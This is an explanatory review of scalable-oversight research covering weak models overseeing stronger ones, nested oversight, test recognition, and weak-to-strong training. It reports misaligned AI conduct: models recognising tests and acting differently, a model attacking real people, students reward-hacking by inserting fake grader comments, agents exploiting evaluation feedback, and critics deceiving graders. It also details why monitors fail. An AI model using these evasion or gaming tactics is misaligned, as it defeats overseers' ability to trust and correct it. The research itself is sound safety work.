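The judge's 51.7% win rate in debate is hardly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, even though it makes debate look by far the safest game. Debate's advantage is that more capable debaters were no harder to judge, because each debate has a capable model on both sides and gains in persuasiveness largely cancel out. The judge's ability mattered more, though it made little difference on one of the other three question sets.

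In Wargames, too, stronger Houdinis did little better than weak ones, and the low success rates there come mainly from weak Guards. Backdoor Code is the worrying case, because extra capability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Unexpectedly, stronger Houdinis did better because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape the Guard than a weaker model's.

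### Nested oversight

A weak Guard that can't oversee a far stronger model directly might do so through a chain of models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if that succeeds, becomes the trusted Guard for the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game, so changing the number of steps can't raise them.

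Shorter steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

Suppose both game ratings rise one point for each point of general Elo. Let D be the total gap in general Elo, n the number of steps, and b the Guard's lead in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

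P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400))]ⁿ.

With a gap of 800 points, the result depends heavily on b:

| Steps | Gap per step | Success per step, b = 400 | Whole chain, b = 400 | Whole chain, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

When the game favours the Guard, four nested steps are much better than one. Eight are worse than four, because the Guard loses 9% of games even to a Houdini no stronger than itself, and each added step repeats that risk. Engels and colleagues prove that when the game favours neither side, a single step is always better than several.

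In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, where the Guard's rating rises faster than the Houdini's, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, a single step was best again because the Houdini's rating rises faster there.

Failures also add up over time. If developers repeat the whole process at intervals of τ and each round fails with probability p, the time until they have a 50% chance of having lost control is

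t = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

With one round a year, a 10% risk per round gives about 6.6 years, and a 1% risk about 69 years.

These calculations rest on several strong assumptions. The researchers measured only single steps, then multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. If the same conditions cause success or failure at every step, the chain succeeds more often than they calculated. If a Guard resembles the next model in the chain, as two versions from one developer would, each step could fail more often than in the games, because capable models tend to share mistakes. The formula also leaves out any second chance to catch a failure.

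The largest assumption is that winning the game makes the overseen model trustworthy. A Guard that spots a hidden flaw stops one bad program but doesn't change the model that wrote it, and the chain works only if that model is an honest Guard in the next round.

### When the model recognises the test

A developer who tests a model before trusting it also assumes that it behaves the same way outside the test, but capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving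 model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The trend extends beyond one company. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

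The 96% figure measures how often the thought occurred, not how often it changed what the model did. A model that suspects a test everywhere, including in real work, can't use the suspicion to behave well only in tests. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that a grader with access to readings of the model's internal states looked for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic didn't report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

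A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares how often models cheated on a task with and without an opening line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is very tentative, according to peralice, and the comparison covers a single environment that was built to tempt models into cheating.

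In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results if the description was right and harmed them if it was wrong. That may explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as the test.

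Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

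Because a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour would be. This is a particular problem when the overseer is less capable than the model, since the overseer will presumably find it harder to design a test that the model can't recognise. It also undermines nested oversight, which makes each model a Guard based on its behaviour in tests.

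### Small gaps, artificial games and older models

Much of this evidence is open to the objection that the gaps are small, the games artificial and the models old. The objection about small gaps is largely right. The models in the oversight games had general Elo ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the widest gap was 274 points, at which the weaker model still wins about 17% of votes. The success rates at 400 points are extrapolated from the fitted lines, assuming no plateau. Success may stop falling if Guards reach the lower plateau, or fall faster than predicted if a much stronger Houdini finds a strategy that none of the tested models could.

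The games are artificial too. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and the models played the Houdini only because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions will eventually yield an estimate of the risk of losing control of AI. The current percentages can't be used as that estimate because they depend on each game's rules.

But graders' accuracy also declines outside games. It fell for ordinary mathematics answers and in Li's study of coding agents, although no one had asked those models to deceive.

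Li's graders also included models from 2026, so the problem hasn't disappeared with newer models. Progress could still help the overseer. In three of the four oversight games, the Guard's rating rose faster with general ability than the Houdini's, so the Guard gains if both players improve by the same amount, while in Backdoor Code the Houdini gains. Which pattern real oversight follows probably depends on the task.

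Monitors can also fail for reasons other than a lack of capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine LLM monitors on a mismatch that a 20-line program could detect every time. The monitors averaged 60.9%, not far above chance, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not detectably do better, though a comparison of nine models would reveal only a large effect. When the prompt told them what to compare, the same models scored close to 100%. A developer can give that kind of instruction only after working out what to look for, which is hardest when the model is more capable than anyone checking it.

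## Getting useful supervision from a weaker grader

A student can learn from a grader that solves fewer problems than the student does, because the grader only has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a rule for this in GRPO. On average, the advantage of the student's correct answers exceeds that of its wrong answers by

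J / σ,

where J is Youden's index, TPR + TNR − 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes correct answers more common if J is positive and rarer if J is negative. Rad and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards.

Even a poor grader can have a positive J. Suppose a student is 70% accurate and the grader has a TPR of 0.98 but a TNR of only 0.17, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B caught Qwen3-32B's errors. J is then 0.15 and σ is about 0.25, so correct answers still lead incorrect ones by 0.61, a little more than a quarter of the 2.18 lead they would have with a perfect grader.

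The rule also explains how a student that is right only 1% of the time can improve, even though a grader with a TPR and TNR of 95% gives 84% of its rewards to wrong answers. Each correct answer has a 95% chance of being rewarded, compared with 5% for each wrong one. The student can improve this way only if it sometimes writes a correct answer.

The rule treats the grader's errors as random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, but accepts every answer that ends with "I have verified this result." J is 0.6, yet the student can earn a reward for any answer, correct or not, by ending it with that sentence.

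*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared random errors with those of real graders. The student, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short Python programs. When the researchers inverted all the test results in a random 20% of groups, the student's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with correct rewards. Inverting a group's results reverses its advantages, so the average training signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 60%, of its full size.

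They then replaced the tests with an LLM that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, come from running the real tests on new problems.

| Source of rewards | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The 4B grader, half the student's size, still produced a large improvement. But the student's real score then fell while the grader's rewards kept rising, which suggests reward hacking. Each grader was tested in only one run, and some of the early gain may come from the student learning to finish answers in the required format.

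Systematic errors don't always grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that wrongly accept some faulty programs. J was positive, and training did not make the wrongly accepted programs more common in any of three model families. In two families, though, their share stayed flat, although the theory predicts that it should shrink.

### A student that overtakes its grader

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report a case in which the student outperformed its grader from the start. Their method, RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward), uses an LLM's judgments as rewards, without an answer key. They used GPT-4o to grade a 7B Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1. On a test from the MIT Integration Bee, a university calculus competition, GPT-4o scored 42%, while the student started at 50% and reached 67%. The student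 was still improving when the researchers stopped the run to limit the cost of using GPT-4o.

Integrals suit a weak grader because they are easier to check than to solve. Finding the integral of x eˣ requires a special technique, but to check the answer (x − 1)eˣ, the grader only has to differentiate it, which gives eˣ + (x − 1)eˣ = x eˣ. The grader saw only the student's final answer, so persuasive reasoning couldn't affect the grade.

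The evidence is thin in places. The competition's qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so 17 points correspond to three or four of them. The researchers also didn't train a comparison student on random rewards, so some of the gain may have had little to do with GPT-4o's judgment. Plesner and colleagues describe one study which found that Qwen models can improve in mathematics even with incorrect rewards, though a later study disputes this.

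Smaller graders were easy to exploit. When Qwen2.5-7B graded its own solutions to number puzzles, the student learned to exploit the grader under three of the four grading prompts, all except the most explicit one.

### Learning from a weak model's labels

A weak model can also supply labels, such as "true" or "false", for a strong student to reproduce. The student often becomes more accurate than the weak model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. A common explanation is that the student already knows a lot about the task from pretraining, so the labels mainly need to show it which task to do.

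Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual measure, performance gap recovered (PGR). In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025),

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with true labels.

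Goel and colleagues ask how a student that is 60% accurate can learn from a supervisor that is 70% accurate and reach 75%. If training on true labels would have brought the student to 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 70)/(80 − 70), or 0.5. They attribute such gains to complementary knowledge. The supervisor was trained on the task and the student had more pretraining, so each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

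In 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used small models, some at the level of GPT-2, to supervise models up to GPT-4. They took the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it the strong model recovered when trained on the supervisor's labels instead. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in capability. On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. This last task is the closest to real oversight, because developers train reward models on such preferences.

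Two changes helped on some tasks. The first added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The second passed labels up through two models of intermediate size, which improved results in chess but helped little on language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences.

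### Will the student copy its supervisor's errors?

The main objection to this approach is that training pushes the student to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would copy its supervisor exactly and PGR would be zero. Errors that follow a simple rule are the most dangerous because the student can learn the rule. If the supervisor takes all sarcastic praise in film reviews as sincere, the student can learn to do the same, whereas random mislabeling has no pattern to learn.

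Burns and colleagues found signs that students copied their supervisors' errors. Students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires true labels.

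There was also evidence against the objection, since larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, and the confidence term reduced copying further. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account that allows for both findings. It proves, in a simplified model, that pretraining can put the student in a position to surpass its supervisor. In that model, the student then improves until the supervisor's bias stops it.

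These findings may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which could make human errors easier for them to copy than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4. Their students had also seen plenty of human-level work in pretraining, so the labels only had to bring out abilities people had already demonstrated, and abilities beyond the human level may be harder to bring out.

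### Choosing which labels to trust

Some of the strongest recent results come from discarding unreliable labels before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether the weak model's answer is right from that model's internal activations. The student then learns only from the answers the network rates most likely to be right. The table compares this method with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels or true labels.

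| Task | Weak model | Student | Weak model's score | Student before | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
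| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

On the first two tasks, the trusted labels did about as well as true ones, but the random weak labels did nearly as well. PGR would make these results look better than they are. With the weak model's 52.6% as the starting point, the student has a PGR of 0.78 on the knowledge questions before it has seen any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score.

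The Qwen student did better at chess than it did when trained on true labels, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, the student scored almost the same, 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, and its examples pushed the student's weights in more consistent directions. With OLMo2 models, training on the filtered examples still produced much worse results than training on true labels.

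The filter also needs true labels for a related task. For the knowledge questions, those labels came from another multiple-choice test. The filter became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess, so it may not help much on a new kind of task that nobody can grade.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better training methods. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

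That figure is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, and some exploited this by keeping lucky runs or working out the true labels of individual test examples. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance.

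### Debate during training

A weak grader may do better if a strong model points out possible errors to it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the student, to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The grader was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Flash Lite could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The student started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

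In a debate, one copy of the student, the solver, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, writes a short critique. The grader reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training on both roles updates the same weights. In the runs without debate, the grader sees only the solution.

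Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to measure the grader's accuracy, but kept it out of training in both cases. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the same correlation between verdict and truth, ρ, that limits how many trusted labels a grader can save. For example, a grader that accepts 63 of 70 correct answers and 15 of 30 wrong ones has an MCC of about 0.44. If the student then learns to get 27 of its 30 wrong answers accepted, the MCC falls to zero, although 66% of the verdicts are still right.

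The student's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training with the answer key. This percentage isn't a PGR, which would measure the gap from the weak model's own score.

The larger difference came after the peak. Without debate, the grader's MCC kept falling, and the student's accuracy declined while its rewards rose. The student had learned to insert comments posing as the grader's or the critic's, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With debate, both MCC and accuracy held up much longer. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

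Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the student to write solutions. Kenton and colleagues don't report a run at the same slower pace without debate.

Debate also gives the critic a reason to mislead the grader. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the grader tended to believe. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, the critic would probably exploit the grader. They also cite a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to fool the grader with false criticisms.

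An extra round of debate, in which the solver answers the critique, can partly make up for a weaker grader. When Kenton and colleagues stopped Flash Lite from reasoning before its verdict and limited its replies to 50 words, adding this round brought the student's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal grader. However, the critic often invented quotations from the solution during the debates.

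### Distilling the difference between two weak models

Ordinary on-policy distillation pulls a student towards its teacher, so a weaker teacher can make it worse. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use two weak models instead, one better than the other, and transfer the difference between them. They build an artificial teacher with the token probabilities

softmax(z_base + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

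The z terms are logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. They come from a frozen copy of the student (z_base), the better weak model (z⁺) and the worse one (z⁻). α scales the difference between z⁺ and z⁻. The student then learns from this teacher by on-policy distillation.

Suppose again that the student has written "5 + 2 × 3 =" and gives the correct "5" a probability of 40% and the wrong "7" 60%. The better weak model gives "5" a probability of 30% and the worse one 10%, so imitating either would make the student worse. But the odds of "5" are 3.86 times as high in the better model as in the worse one. With α set to 1, the artificial teacher multiplies the student's odds of 0.67 by 3.86, which gives odds of 2.57, or a probability of 72% for "5".

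Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of difference with Qwen3-8B as the student. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions.

| Better model | Worse model | Better model's score | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 4B before it | 48.8% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 14.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| 4B with a correct hint | 4B with a wrong hint | 14.9% (no hint) | 17.0% | 18.4% |

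The first row has the largest gain, but its 4B model was far better at mathematics than the student, so it was smaller but not weaker at the task. Ordinary distillation from that model reached 46.5%. The second row is the best evidence for learning from weaker models, because the student improved by six points even though both sources scored below it. The hints in the third row require a reference solution to each problem, and the gain was small.

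The method assumes that whatever makes one small model better than another would also improve the student. If both small models make an error equally often, it cancels out, but a bad habit that is stronger in the better model would pass to the student. With a low α, the student learns little, while a high α moves the artificial teacher too far from what the student would write.

### Proof checkers

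A mechanical proof checker is the extreme case of a grader less capable than the model it grades. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, has a small core program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The core can't search for a proof, but it can check one that no person was able to find. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture dates from 2002 and concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many optimization problems.

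*Checking the Checkers* groups Lean with program tests because both run an answer instead of judging how convincing it looks. But tests try only some inputs, while a Lean proof must cover every case the theorem describes. A false formal statement can't pass unless Lean's core has a bug or the proof adds its own assumptions, which Lean can list.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and a programmer represents the balance as a natural number. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so the formal balance can't be negative, and Lean will accept the proof even if the real software allows overdrafts.

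Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition behind it, although this is usually much less work than reading the proof. For a well-known conjecture, mathematicians can compare the formal version with the published one. For a claim such as "this program is safe", deciding what to state may be harder than proving it. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded only for whether Lean accepts the proof, it can earn the reward by proving an easier statement than the one intended.

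### What each method assumes about the stronger model

| Method | What the stronger model must do | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from a weak grader | Sometimes find correct answers, and not find an easier way to get accepted | A task that is easier to check than to solve |
| Labels from a weak model | Learn the task rather than the supervisor's errors | Labels whose errors are hard to imitate |
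| Debate | Find errors and explain them to the grader | Rules that keep either side from winning by persuasion alone |
| Weak-to-strong distillation | Benefit from what improves smaller models | Two weak models and their token probabilities |
| Proof checking | Write a complete formal proof | A formal statement with the intended meaning |

These assumptions would be hardest to rely on if the stronger model worked against its overseers. Weak labels and distillation are both meant to bring out or extend what a model can do, and the experiments on them didn't include a model that was hiding its abilities. Kenton and colleagues came closer by telling the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame that instruction with or without debate, but they call this a relatively mild test, and a goal learned in training might be harder to remove.

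Debate also depends on rivalry between two copies of the same model. Splitting the reward between them encourages the critic to expose the solver's errors, but it may not be enough if both copies have a goal that matters more to them than the reward. A proof checker avoids this problem because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the aims of the model that wrote it. However, few of the tasks people want to oversee have a formal statement.

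For the other tasks, developers may not be able to tell whether a method has worked, because calculating PGR or MCC requires true answers. Without them, nobody can be sure whether a student that disagrees with its weaker supervisor has corrected an error or made one.
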